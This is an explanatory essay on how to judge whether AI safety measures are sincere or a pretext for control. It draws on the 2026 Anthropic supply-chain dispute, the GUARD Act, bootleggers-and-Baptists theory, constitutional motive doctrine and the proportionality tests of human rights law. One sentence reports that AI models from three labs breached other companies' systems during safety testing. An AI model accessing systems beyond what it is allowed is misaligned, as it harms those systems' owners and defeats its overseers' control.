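# When AI safety reasons are a pretext for control, and how to tell

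## What it means for a safety reason to be a pretext

A pretext is a reason people give to hide their real reason for doing something. When governments and companies restrict AI in the name of preventing harm, those they restrict often suspect that the real aim is control.

In February and March 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic had just publicly refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. It sued, arguing that officials were punishing it for what it had said.

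The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, would make companies verify the age of anyone who uses an AI companion, a chatbot that simulates a personal relationship. Its sponsors say they want to protect children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, titled its post on the first draft *A Surveillance Mandate Disguised As Child Safety*.

Companies draw the same suspicion when they limit their users or rivals. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia got much of the AI industry to back an open letter defending models that anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign it. In *ai safety*, the technology site Techdirt's collection of posts on the subject, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

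A few terms make these disputes easier to compare. A *measure* is any rule, order, contract term or product restriction that its authors defend as a way to prevent harm. The *stated harm* is the harm they say it will prevent. *Tailoring*, or fit, is how closely the measure's restrictions match the causes of that harm. The side with the *burden of proof* loses if the evidence leaves a question open. *Deference* is a court's willingness to accept an official's judgment without fully testing it. American judges defer most readily on national security. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are available for anyone to download, run and change.

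### A counterfactual definition

A stated reason is a pretext when it would not have produced the measure on its own and an undeclared aim did. One can test this by imagining a world with the same stated harm and the same evidence about it, but without the undeclared aim. If the measure would not exist in that world, the stated reason was a pretext.

American courts ask a version of this question when someone claims that officials retaliated against speech. Judge Rita Lin applied the test in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided Anthropic's suit. The company first had to show that its speech was "a substantial motivating factor" in what the government did. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate. Relying on an earlier appeals ruling,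 Lin explained that it is not enough to prove that officials *could* have reached the same decision. The government has to show that these officials, with their actual priorities, would have reached it, because an agency can nearly always find a respectable reason afterwards for which somebody might have acted.

The question for Anthropic was roughly whether the same penalties would have followed if the company had quietly turned down the contract terms. Lin held in August 2026 that the government had not shown they would have. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit looked at much the same facts and found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had led to its exclusion. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

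Motives often come mixed, and the definition sorts the combinations:

| Would the stated reason alone have produced the measure? | Would the undeclared aim alone have produced it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Sincere measure, even if somebody also profits from it |
| Yes | Yes | Mixed motives; the measure would exist anyway |
| No | Yes | Pretext |
| No | No, it took both | Mixed motives; the measure depends on each |

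Suppose a regulator is mildly worried about a chatbot's medical advice and mildly annoyed with the company's chief executive, and neither feeling would have moved it to act without the other. Calling the worry a "pretext" overstates the matter, because the worry was real and helped cause the order. Under the rule that Lin applied, the regulator would still lose if the annoyance was over protected speech, since it would not have issued the order without that annoyance. But a regulator whose worry was enough by itself would win, whatever its private feelings.

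Under this definition, a safety reason can be a pretext even when the stated harm is real, and a real danger makes a better pretext than an invented one. Officials who act only on a mistaken fear are not using a pretext.

Pretext is harder to define for a legislature because its members can have different motives. Five senators from both parties sponsored the GUARD Act. If one of them privately wanted identity checks across the internet, the bill would count as a pretext only if it would have failed to advance without people who wanted the same thing.

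### What the undeclared aim can be

Nearly every safety measure controls somebody. A rule that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen restricts what the chatbot can tell people, and the people who wrote it would readily say so. A safety reason can be called a pretext only if the measure involves control that the stated harm doesn't explain and that the people behind it don't admit to wanting.

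Speech is the most familiar target of such control. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026), a lawyer who has spent some 18 months fighting foreign internet regulators for clients, argues against a proposal to place outside safety evaluators inside AI companies. He expects the evaluators to do to AI models what "online safety" organizations did to social media, and they would also have the advantage of access to internal systems. Much of his argument would hold even if every evaluator were sincere, because his larger claim is that the state is a bad custodian of any powerful publishing technology.

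Safety rules may also hurt competition, because small companies can't afford to comply or because only large companies have seen the rules. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House had reviewed a framework for testing AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but was withholding it from the public. Critics warned that Washington might be deciding which companies get a head start.

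A measure whose stated purpose is to keep some people out can be a cover for surveillance. Fight for the Future (2026), a group that campaigns against online identity checks, called the GUARD Act "A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks" because a company cannot tell which of its users are children without checking the adults too.

In the Anthropic case, Lin found that officials wanted to punish a critic by making a public example of the company. A related motive is gaining leverage over a firm to win something it might still concede. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to read both threats as assessments of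 the same danger, and they make more sense as two ways to pressure Anthropic to agree.

### Who makes the accusation

Groups with different politics share the suspicion. In June 2026, FIRE, EFF et al.'s *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) supported Anthropic on behalf of groups including the free-speech foundation FIRE, EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress.

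The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made an early and blunt accusation of pretext in 2024. The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that study the risks of AI models, had just agreed to work together. Heritage called their partnership a "thinly veiled attempt to exert control" over what AI can say and do. It offered little evidence about the institutes themselves, relying mostly on the European Union's AI Act, whose vague criteria for "systemic risk" could catch open-source projects, and on a 185% rise in AI-related lobbying in 2023. A vague law is a problem for the people under it, but it doesn't show that the safety reasons are a pretext, because sincere legislators often write vague laws too.

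*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, traces people who moved from countering disinformation to AI governance. One of them proposed in 2021 that Facebook could delay Donald Trump's posts or limit how often he posted, and in 2023 joined a committee advising OpenAI on grants for public participation in setting AI rules. The foundation worries that whoever defines "safe" AI will gain influence over what the tools say and who may use them. Career histories like these are fair evidence that some people in the field are comfortable with restricting speech, but weak evidence on the counterfactual, because plenty of people with no such history also want outside evaluators.

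Matthew Petti makes a similar complaint in a September 22, 2026 essay for Reason, a libertarian magazine, but he treats the proposals as sincere. He argues that would-be regulators and industry leaders are pushing to keep AI "in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly" because of an "almost religious belief" in coming superintelligence, and that their proposals are harmful.

One common suspicion on the left is that AI companies talk about safety to hide that they are doing nothing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, with outside evaluators inside the companies and common limits on the pace of progress. The journalist Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found these ideas "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. This is not strictly an accusation of pretext,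 because there is no measure for the safety reason to justify. Legum also quotes the investor Roger McNamee, who does make such an accusation. He suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI, facing cheap Chinese competition just ahead of their planned share offerings, want the government to ban open-source rivals "in the interest of safety". The two suspicions are compatible only if the companies want weak rules for themselves and strong ones for everybody else, which is possible but would take evidence about particular proposals to show. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, holds that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not devise it.

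Officials have made the accusation too. Anthropic defended its two military limits partly on safety grounds, saying Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. The government publicly responded that the company was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Each side accused the other of presenting a grab for control as a precaution.

### The case for sincerity

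Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the fullest reply to the claim that AI safety is a commercial scheme. Part of his reply is that people with nothing to sell are also worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably bad and permanent, at 10% or higher. Others gave up money to warn about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, at a possible cost of $2 million in equity.

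The other part addresses the counterfactual more directly. Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he hoped AI organizations could cooperate on safety, and a policy adviser he had hired pitched OpenAI's executives on a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. The adviser recalls that OpenAI's president could not see how this would help the company beat competitors. This is about as close as anyone will get to observing Amodei without the motive that critics attribute to him, and an early form of his 2026 proposal was already recognizable.

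This is good evidence that the fear is genuine, and it makes the pure "corporate plot" story hard to believe. But it proves less than Alexander's title suggests. A person can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer the safeguard that hurts a competitor. A record of sincere worry about an arms race also doesn't show why a company takes a particular position on open-weight models nine years later.

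The harms have also become harder to dismiss. Nolan noted in August 2026 that Meta had become the third major AI laboratory, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. EFF itself writes of the GUARD Act that "the concerns driving this bill are real", since some AI systems have had troubling interactions with vulnerable users, including minors. Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously. After criticism, lawmakers also narrowed the bill from nearly every chatbot to AI companions. Sponsors whose real aim was universal identity checks would have had reason to resist that change, so it counts in the sponsors' favor, but only somewhat, because the age checks survived and the maximum fine rose from $100,000 to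 $250,000 per violation.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone judging such a measure can make two mistakes. One is to accept a pretext. The target is then punished for a danger it may not pose, while the stated harm, if it is real, gets a remedy that nobody designed to fix it. Bystanders are harmed too. Lin cited a brief from 38 people working on AI who said that the action against Anthropic chilled professional debate about the risks of frontier models, and trade associations reported that government contractors feared similar treatment. Over time, each exposed pretext also gives the public a reason to ignore the next warning, even if it is true.

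The other mistake is to reject a sound measure as a pretext. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. About a year later, administration officials were reconsidering because of a new frontier model, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Vance could have been right about the companies' motives and the danger could still have been real. Rejecting a sound measure allows the harm it would have prevented, which is easy to overlook because nobody complains about the absence of a safeguard that was never adopted.

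Guarding against either mistake makes the other more likely. Let *p* be the probability that a measure is a pretext, *A* the harm from letting a pretext stand, and *R* the harm from losing a sound measure. Upholding the measure has an expected harm of *p* × *A*, and striking it down has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *R*, so striking it down is better when *p* is greater than *R* / (*A* + *R*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, which matches the "more likely than not" standard of ordinary civil cases. If losing the measure would be nine times as bad as tolerating a pretext, a judge should be 90% sure before striking it down. If tolerating a pretext would be nine times as bad, 10% is enough. People who weigh these harms differently can therefore disagree about whether a measure should stand, even if they agree on every fact about it, including how likely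 it is to be a pretext.

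## Poor fit and hidden motive are different faults

People who want to know how likely a measure is to be a pretext usually look first at its fit. If a rule restricts a lot that has nothing to do with the stated harm, they suspect its authors of wanting something else. The suspicion is often reasonable, but a clumsy rule may be sincere and a well-made rule may serve a hidden interest. Fit is a fact about the measure and the harm, while motive is a fact about the people who adopted it. The two can vary separately:

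| | Honest motive | Hidden motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good fit | A company that fears bioterrorism stops its chatbot from explaining how to grow pathogens. | A regulator orders the only chatbot that still explains this to stop, but would have ignored it if the company had not criticized him. |
| Poor fit | The GUARD Act's first draft demanded age checks for nearly every chatbot, if its sponsors really meant to protect children. | Officials told all federal agencies to drop Anthropic over two military limits, in order to punish a critic, as Judge Lin saw it. |

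The bottom row uses real examples, and people disagree about where they belong. EFF would move the GUARD Act's draft to the right, while under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the Anthropic dispute, that example would move to the left. Only the bottom-right cell combines both faults, so a critic who proves that a rule is badly drawn still has to prove that its authors had a hidden motive.

The legal scholar Lawrence Alexander, in *Introduction* (1978), imagined a sincere measure that fits its purpose extremely badly. A city council bans the burning of American flags on streets and sidewalks because its members believe that nothing else there can catch fire. The council only wants to prevent fires, though the ordinance looks like an attack on protest. Alexander reasoned that the ordinance was invalid from the start if judged by its effects. Judged by motive, it was valid when passed, but a failure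 to repeal it becomes suspect once somebody points out that other things burn. Legislators who write rules for AI often misunderstand the technology too, and how they respond to correction is better evidence of their motives than the first draft.

Poor fit can also come from regulators trying to limit their own work and mistakes. The economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and at first assumed that regulators chose expensive rules because they didn't know economics. But many of them knew it well, and in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) he concluded that they preferred a simple rule for everybody because it involved fewer decisions to get wrong and was easier to enforce. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution equally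 well for much less money. A regulator who treats all chatbots alike may just be avoiding the work of telling them apart.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle is better known for explaining why businesses sometimes want costly rules. His example was the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers supported them too because, as Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, legal alcohol competed with their untaxed moonshine. Yandle thought such alliances succeed best where the public has a serious concern and the "solution" also moves money to a particular group.

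In Roger McNamee's suspicion about open-weight models, Anthropic and OpenAI are the bootleggers. But the AI case is less clear-cut than Yandle's, because the same person can be both bootlegger and Baptist. Dario Amodei feared superintelligence before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic might now gain from limits on its rivals.

The theory explains how a rule can win enough support to pass, but it doesn't show that the moral reason was a pretext. Lee notes that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get the ban. If the Baptists would have won without them, the motive behind the ban was sincere and the bootleggers happened to benefit. If the ban needed both groups' support, the motives behind it were mixed.

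The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by looking only at where it came from. "They profit, so the danger isn't real" is an example. Any harm from Sunday drinking is the same whether or not moonshine sellers profit from a ban. "They profit, so it is a pretext" is harder to dismiss, because whether a measure is a pretext does depend on where it came from. But the inference is still weak, because it needs two more premises that the profit alone doesn't establish. The people who profit must have brought the measure about, and they must have been unwilling to do so without the profit.

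A profiting backer is weak evidence of pretext if sincere measures often have one too. Dudley, in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), applied Yandle's theory to her own years in government and called the pattern universal. Suppose that nine in ten pretexts and eight in ten sincere measures have a backer who profits. Someone who is 30% sure that a measure is a pretext should be only about 33% sure after learning that a backer profits.

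A backer's interest matters more when the evidence for the harm is the backer's own word. If a company says its unreleased model is too dangerous to share and no outsider has tested it, people have good reason to discount the claim. The model may still be dangerous, though, and an independent test would be better evidence than speculation about the company's finances.

The details of a measure can reveal more than its list of supporters. Baptists want nobody to sell alcohol on Sundays, while bootleggers want the bars closed but their own sales left alone. If a legislature closes the bars and also cuts the budget for catching bootleggers, the poor fit is good evidence of a hidden motive, because the measure departs from the Baptists' purpose in exactly the way that benefits the bootleggers.

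### The case against asking about motive

If a measure fits well, it isn't obvious that the motive for adopting it should matter. In two cases, the US Supreme Court gave the classic argument for ignoring motive.

In March 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The year before, Congress had made it a crime to knowingly destroy a draft card. O'Brien argued that the law's purpose was to suppress speech, and he had some evidence. A Senate committee had complained of "defiant" destruction by "dissident persons", and Karst's encyclopedia entry on the case treats it as clear from the law's history that it was aimed at antiwar protest.

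The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law anyway in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for the Court, found the fit good because the cards proved that their holders had registered and reminded them to report changes of address, among other uses. He could think of no narrower way to keep the cards available than to ban their destruction. He then held that an alleged motive was not grounds for striking down an otherwise valid law.

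In the second case, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, integrated its parks, golf courses and zoo after a court found its segregated facilities unlawful. But it closed four swimming pools and gave up its lease on a fifth, saying it couldn't run integrated pools safely or economically. The Supreme Court upheld the closures by five votes to four in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), although Justice Hugo Black acknowledged some evidence that the real reason was opposition to integration.

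The argument in the two opinions runs roughly as follows:

1. A legislature has many members, and judges can't reliably tell what moved them. One member may give a speech for reasons that the others don't share.
2. The legislature had the power to pass this text, and the text has no unconstitutional effect.
3. If judges struck the law down for its motive, the legislature could pass the same text again for different reasons or, as Warren put it, after a "wiser" speech.
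4. Striking it down would therefore be futile, and it would rest on guesswork.

The first premise is about proof, and its strength depends on how many people acted. The House of Representatives passed the draft-card law by 393 votes to 1 after two members had spoken on it. Guessing what motivated 393 people is much harder than finding out why one cabinet secretary threatened Anthropic or why one chief executive approved a restriction on a product. Many AI measures come from individuals or small groups.

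The third premise is the weak one. If a law was a pretext, a legislature that gave up the hidden aim would have no sufficient reason to pass it again. If it found new reasons and sincerely acted on them, the ruling would have done some good, because the law would then have an honest basis. If it only gave better speeches, the second law would be a pretext too. Alexander suggested that a court could strike down such a law until the legislature re-enacts it with proper motives.

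The worry about futility still has some merit. When judges punish officials for a candid remark, other officials learn to keep quiet, and the next pretext is harder to detect. Judges therefore have reason to rely on more than speeches, and they have since developed ways to do so. Eisenberg (1986), in *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)*, writes that two Supreme Court decisions in 1976 and 1977 undermined the claim that motive is irrelevant.

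### What motive adds

The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely had defended a role for motive in 1970, between the two rulings. As Alexander describes the theory, motive matters where the law governs how officials make a choice but permits a range of outcomes. In jury selection, for example, a defendant has no right to any particular twelve jurors, so nobody can detect a wrong by looking at who was chosen. But if the law requires a random draw and a clerk handpicks the jurors, the defendant has a complaint, even if a random draw could have produced the same jury.

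Government purchasing is similar. The Pentagon doesn't have to buy AI from any particular company, and it can drop a supplier for many ordinary reasons. Because nearly any outcome is allowed, a test of fit can rule out few decisions. If it is wrong to drop a supplier for its public criticism, it is wrong because of the motive.

In *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996), Elena Kagan, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, argued that American free-speech law is best understood as "a kind of motive-hunting", despite what the Court said in *O'Brien*. She reasoned that legislators can easily invent good reasons, so judges who asked about motive directly would often get it wrong. In her view, judges test for motive indirectly, by asking how important the stated purpose is and how closely the law fits it.

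Both questions are indirect ways of asking whether the law would exist without the bad motive. Kagan reasoned that the more important the purpose, the more likely officials would have pursued it without hostility to the speech they restricted. If a law restricts more speech than its purpose requires, officials may be trying to suppress ideas. If it leaves alone other speech that causes the same harm, the purpose may be a pretext. She cites a ban on showing nudity at drive-in cinemas in Jacksonville, Florida. The Supreme Court didn't accept it as a traffic-safety rule, because many other scenes would distract drivers just as much.

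Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had expressed the idea in *Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a 30% quota for minority-owned businesses in city contracts. She wrote that strict tests serve to "smoke out" illegitimate uses of race, and that a close enough fit leaves "little or no possibility" that the real motive was prejudice. Only four justices, one short of a majority, supported that part of her opinion.

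O'Connor's "little or no possibility" is too strong, at least outside the strict review of racial classifications. In the table, the regulator's measure against the pathogen chatbot fits very well, but a grudge caused it. Close fit is good evidence that a sincere official could have adopted the measure, but that isn't enough under the test Lin applied. Kagan is more careful than O'Connor. She concedes that indirect tests sometimes give the wrong answer and defends them only as less error-prone than asking about motive directly.

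Kagan also considers why anyone should care about motive for its own sake. She borrows Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's comparison between stumbling over a dog and kicking it. The bruise may be the same, but the kick expresses contempt. People who find this persuasive will object to a pretext even if it does no extra harm. Others may prefer the more practical point in Kagan's footnote, that a dog has more reason to fear another kick than another stumble.

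### Two legislatures, one text

Suppose two states pass identical laws that let a commissioner delay the release of any AI model that poses an "unreasonable risk". Legislators in the first state fear engineered pandemics. Legislators in the second want leverage over companies whose chatbots criticize the governor, and would not have passed a law otherwise. On the day they pass, the two laws fit the risk equally well.

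Alexander saw that such a pair of laws is awkward for anyone who thinks that only effects matter. Suppose a court examines the second state's law more strictly because of the bad motive behind it, and the law fails. Consistency then requires striking down the first state's law too, although nobody had reason to suspect the legislators who passed it. Alexander compared this to a lawsuit in which several juries reach the same verdict and one jury turns out to have been biased. Throwing out only that jury's verdict is natural, but a person who cares only about whether the verdict is correct will struggle to justify it.

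The best answer is that a law's effects unfold over years, and motive helps to predict them. The argument has three steps:

1. The law leaves the commissioner many choices, such as which models to delay, for how long, and whether to ask for wider powers.
2. People who passed a law for a hidden aim will tend to use those choices, or appoint someone who uses them, to serve that aim.
3. The same text will therefore probably do different things in the two states.

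Alexander also had an example of this. A city may lawfully open a public pool or have none. Suppose white and black residents want to swim on alternate days, and the city opens the pool only on the days when white residents want to swim. Each decision looks permissible by itself, but the city is covertly following the rule "pools for whites only". Anyone who knows that rule can predict what the city will do tomorrow, which they couldn't do from today's order alone.

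The second step is weaker if power changes hands. An election can put people who think like the other state's legislators in charge of the sincere state's law, and its drafters' good intentions will then protect nobody. The first step depends on the text. If the law only barred chatbots from giving instructions for making smallpox, a commissioner could do very little to abuse it, and the legislators' motives would hardly change its effects. Motive is therefore most useful for predicting a measure's effects where officials have the most discretion.

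American courts have acted as though they agree. Kagan describes *Saia v. New York* (1948), in which the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a police chief decide, without any stated standard, who could use loudspeakers that annoyed people in the street. A few months later, in *Kovacs v. Cooper*, the Court upheld a flat ban on sound trucks and loudspeakers on public streets, which silenced more people but gave officials no discretion to favor some speakers over others.

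The two faults also need different remedies. Legislators can fix poor fit by narrowing the rule. Narrowing does less to address a hidden motive, unless it removes the discretion officials would use to act on that motive.

### Function creep

A measure can have a good fit and an honest motive when people adopt it and still end up serving other ends. This is usually called *function creep*. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a small extension of what the system already does, but the system ends up doing a different kind of job.

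The British internet provider BT ran a filter called Cleanfeed, which worked alongside the Internet Watch Foundation to block images of child sexual abuse. In 2011 six film studios asked a judge to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The original Newzbin had lost an earlier case, disappeared, and then come back offshore. The studios won in the High Court in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation and others -v- British Telecommunications PLC* (2011). According to a published summary of the case, BT had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems and could not now deny it. ISPreview's *Court Ruling Forces UK ISP BT to Block Piracy Websites* (2011) reported that BT would have to adapt Cleanfeed to cover the site.

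Neither stage involved a pretext. BT's filter really was for blocking images of child abuse, and the studios said openly that they wanted to protect their films. The judge found the order proportionate and compatible with the right to free expression, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, so the new use may well have been a good one. The change was hardly "imperceptible", since it came through a public judgment, but the case otherwise fits Koops's idea well. Blocking one more site looked like a small addition, but it meant that a tool for stopping crimes against children was now also used to enforce commercial rights.

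Critics of AI safety measures can fairly cite this history as a warning, but not as evidence of anyone's original motive. Film studios later found BT's filter useful, but that doesn't cast doubt on BT's reasons for blocking child-abuse images. The mere possibility of creep also counts for little against a particular measure. An essay from the AI Now Institute, responding to Koops, argues that repurposing is the normal way algorithmic systems operate and that people should expect it.

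However, some measures are much easier to repurpose than others. A company can extend a filter for questions about pathogens to cover politics by changing what the filter looks for, but it can't do much like that with a better lock on its data center. Because BT could block one kind of material, people argued that it should be made to block another. An AI company that builds a general-purpose filter should expect similar demands, however good its reasons for building it.

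## The proportionality test in human rights law

Judges in much of the world use a *proportionality test* to check how well a measure fits its purpose. Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, traces the test to German courts, mainly in Prussia, that used it in the late nineteenth century to review police measures against people's liberty or property. American courts have related tests.

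The test has five steps, and a measure has to pass all of them. The failures in this table are all imaginary responses to one danger, that a chatbot will help a terrorist grow a pathogen:

| Step | What it asks | A measure that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis in law | Does a clear, public rule authorize the measure? | An official phones AI companies and tells them to block "risky" biology. |
| Legitimate aim | Is the purpose one that can justify limiting a right? | A rule stops chatbots from criticizing the health ministry. |
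| Suitability | Can the measure reduce the stated harm at all? | A rule makes chatbots add a warning that any terrorist would ignore. |
| Necessity | Would something less restrictive reduce the harm as well? | A rule bans all answers about biology, although a ban on laboratory instructions would work equally well. |
| Balancing | Is the good it does worth the burden? | A rule shuts down every chatbot to remove a tiny risk that nothing else could remove. |

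Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects freedom of expression. This includes the freedom to seek and receive information, so a rule about what chatbots may say restricts their users, whether or not the companies have rights. Article 19(3) allows a restriction only if the law provides for it and it is necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. AI safety isn't on this list, but a rule against helping terrorists grow pathogens could rest on public health or national security.

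The government bears the burden of proof. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the treaty, and its *General comment No. 34* (2011), which interprets Article 19, requires a state to identify the precise threat and show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat. Canada has a similar rule under its Charter of Rights and Freedoms. According to the Department of Justice Canada's guide *Section 1*, a challenger first has to show that a measure limits a right. The government then has to justify the limit on the balance of probabilities, usually with "cogent and persuasive" evidence. The challenger never has to prove officials' motives, whereas Anthropic's retaliation claim had to begin with evidence of them.

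### A basis in law

A law that restricts expression has to be public, and precise enough for people to know how to obey it. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that such a law may not give "unfettered discretion" to the officials who enforce it. The imaginary law that lets a commissioner delay any AI model posing an "unreasonable risk" would probably fail this test unless other provisions define what makes a risk unreasonable. A framework for testing models that officials enforced but kept secret would fail the requirement that the law be public.

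Few laws fail this step in practice. The Department of Justice Canada notes that Canadian courts rarely find a law too vague to count as law. But the step is a useful check on informal pressure, because an official who privately pressures a company usually hasn't written down a rule that anyone could challenge. Internal guidelines don't qualify as law in Canada either, though a published policy with binding rules can.

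### A legitimate aim

This step comes closest to a direct test for pretext. Canadian courts look for the government's actual objective when it adopted the measure. A government may shift its emphasis over the years, but it can't defend an old law with a new purpose. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a guide to when states may limit Covenant rights, bar states from applying a limit for any purpose other than the one they prescribed it for. They also forbid states to use national security as a pretext for "vague or arbitrary limitations". Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a comparable ban on hidden purposes.

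How a government words its aim can decide the rest of the case. Almost any restriction serves an aim as broad as "AI safety", and Canadian courts treat such abstract objectives with suspicion. They also don't accept a description of the measure as its purpose, because only a ban on discussing viruses could achieve the aim "to stop chatbots from discussing viruses". A better aim is "to make it harder for untrained people to grow dangerous viruses", because a court can then ask whether a narrower rule would also achieve it.

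China's rules for generative AI show why a court should check the aim of each provision separately. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Their stated aims are to promote the healthy development of the technology, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organizations. Article 4 requires companies to work against discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and make their services more accurate and reliable. The same article also requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from generating content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms the country's image.

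China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so Article 19 doesn't bind it as a treaty party. The article's test still distinguishes clearly between these duties. The rules on discrimination and privacy protect the rights of others, and a labeling rule can do so by making fraud harder. The political limits need a different justification. The Chinese government could cite national security or public order, both of which Article 19(3) lists as grounds for restricting speech. But under the Siracusa Principles, a state may invoke national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. That would cover a ban on chatbots helping to plan an armed uprising, but not a ban on chatbots making the case for competitive elections. The UN Human Rights Committee also says that no ground in Article 19(3) can ever justify silencing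 advocates of multi-party democracy. The rule about the country's image is even harder to justify, because states may not use the protection of reputations to shield themselves from criticism.

The Chinese measures require a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which is also evidence of their purpose. A government worried mainly about pathogens or hacking would look at what a model can do, since even a model with very few users could be dangerous in those ways. Still, the political limits are not a pretext in the sense defined earlier, because the government states them openly in the measures. They fail at this step wherever they reach peaceful criticism, because suppressing it is not a legitimate aim.

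### Suitability

Canada's version of the test is named after David Oakes, who was charged with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking. The law then presumed that anyone caught with narcotics was a trafficker unless he proved otherwise. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that curbing the drug trade was important enough to justify limiting a right. But it found it irrational to infer from a small amount of a drug that its owner meant to sell it, and it struck down the presumption. A law presuming that anyone who asks a chatbot about anthrax is planning an attack would have the same flaw.

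Few measures fail this step. Canadian courts have since called it "not particularly onerous", and a measure passes if one can reasonably suppose that it may further its goal. The courts also now consider at a later step whether a presumption is rational in itself, so Oakes might win today for a slightly different reason.

A measure also does not have to work perfectly to be suitable. People often object to limits on chatbots because a determined attacker could find the information elsewhere. The European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, answered a similar objection in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), which concerned a law requiring phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. Criminals could avoid the law by using anonymous services or services it did not cover. The court accepted that this made the law less effective but not unsuitable,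 because the records still gave investigators additional ways to solve serious crimes.

The gap matters at the later steps, because a measure that prevents less harm can justify only a smaller burden. But if attackers can get exactly the same help elsewhere with no extra effort, the measure prevents nothing and should fail at this step.

### Necessity

The UN Human Rights Committee says that banning commercial advertising in one language to protect another is unnecessary if the state could protect that language without restricting speech. But it found it necessary to move a teacher who had published hostile material about a religious community to a job outside the classroom, to protect children of that faith. The committee also says that restrictions on internet services should generally target specific content, so banning a whole chatbot over one category of answers would be hard to defend.

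In *Digital Rights Ireland*, a law with a serious aim failed the proportionality test. A 2006 EU directive required companies to keep, for six months to two years, records of who contacted whom, when, how and from where, but not of what they said. A digital-rights company sued in Ireland, and more than 11,000 people challenged the Austrian law implementing it. The European Court of Justice accepted the aim of fighting serious crime and terrorism and found the directive suitable for it, but declared the directive invalid because it went beyond what was strictly necessary.

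The judges had several complaints:

- The directive covered "practically the entire European population", including people with no link of any kind to serious crime.
- It made no exception for people such as lawyers, whose communications national law keeps confidential.
- It didn't confine the records to a period, a place or a group of people connected with a threat.
- Police didn't need approval from a court or independent body before looking at the records, and the directive set no objective limits on who could see them or for which crimes.
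- It required at least six months' storage for every kind of record, however useful or useless that kind was.

The directive failed without anybody having to show that the EU's legislators secretly wanted mass surveillance. Most of the same complaints would apply to a rule that made AI companies keep every chatbot conversation in case the police later wanted to look for people planning attacks. Such a rule would arguably be worse, because it would store what people said.

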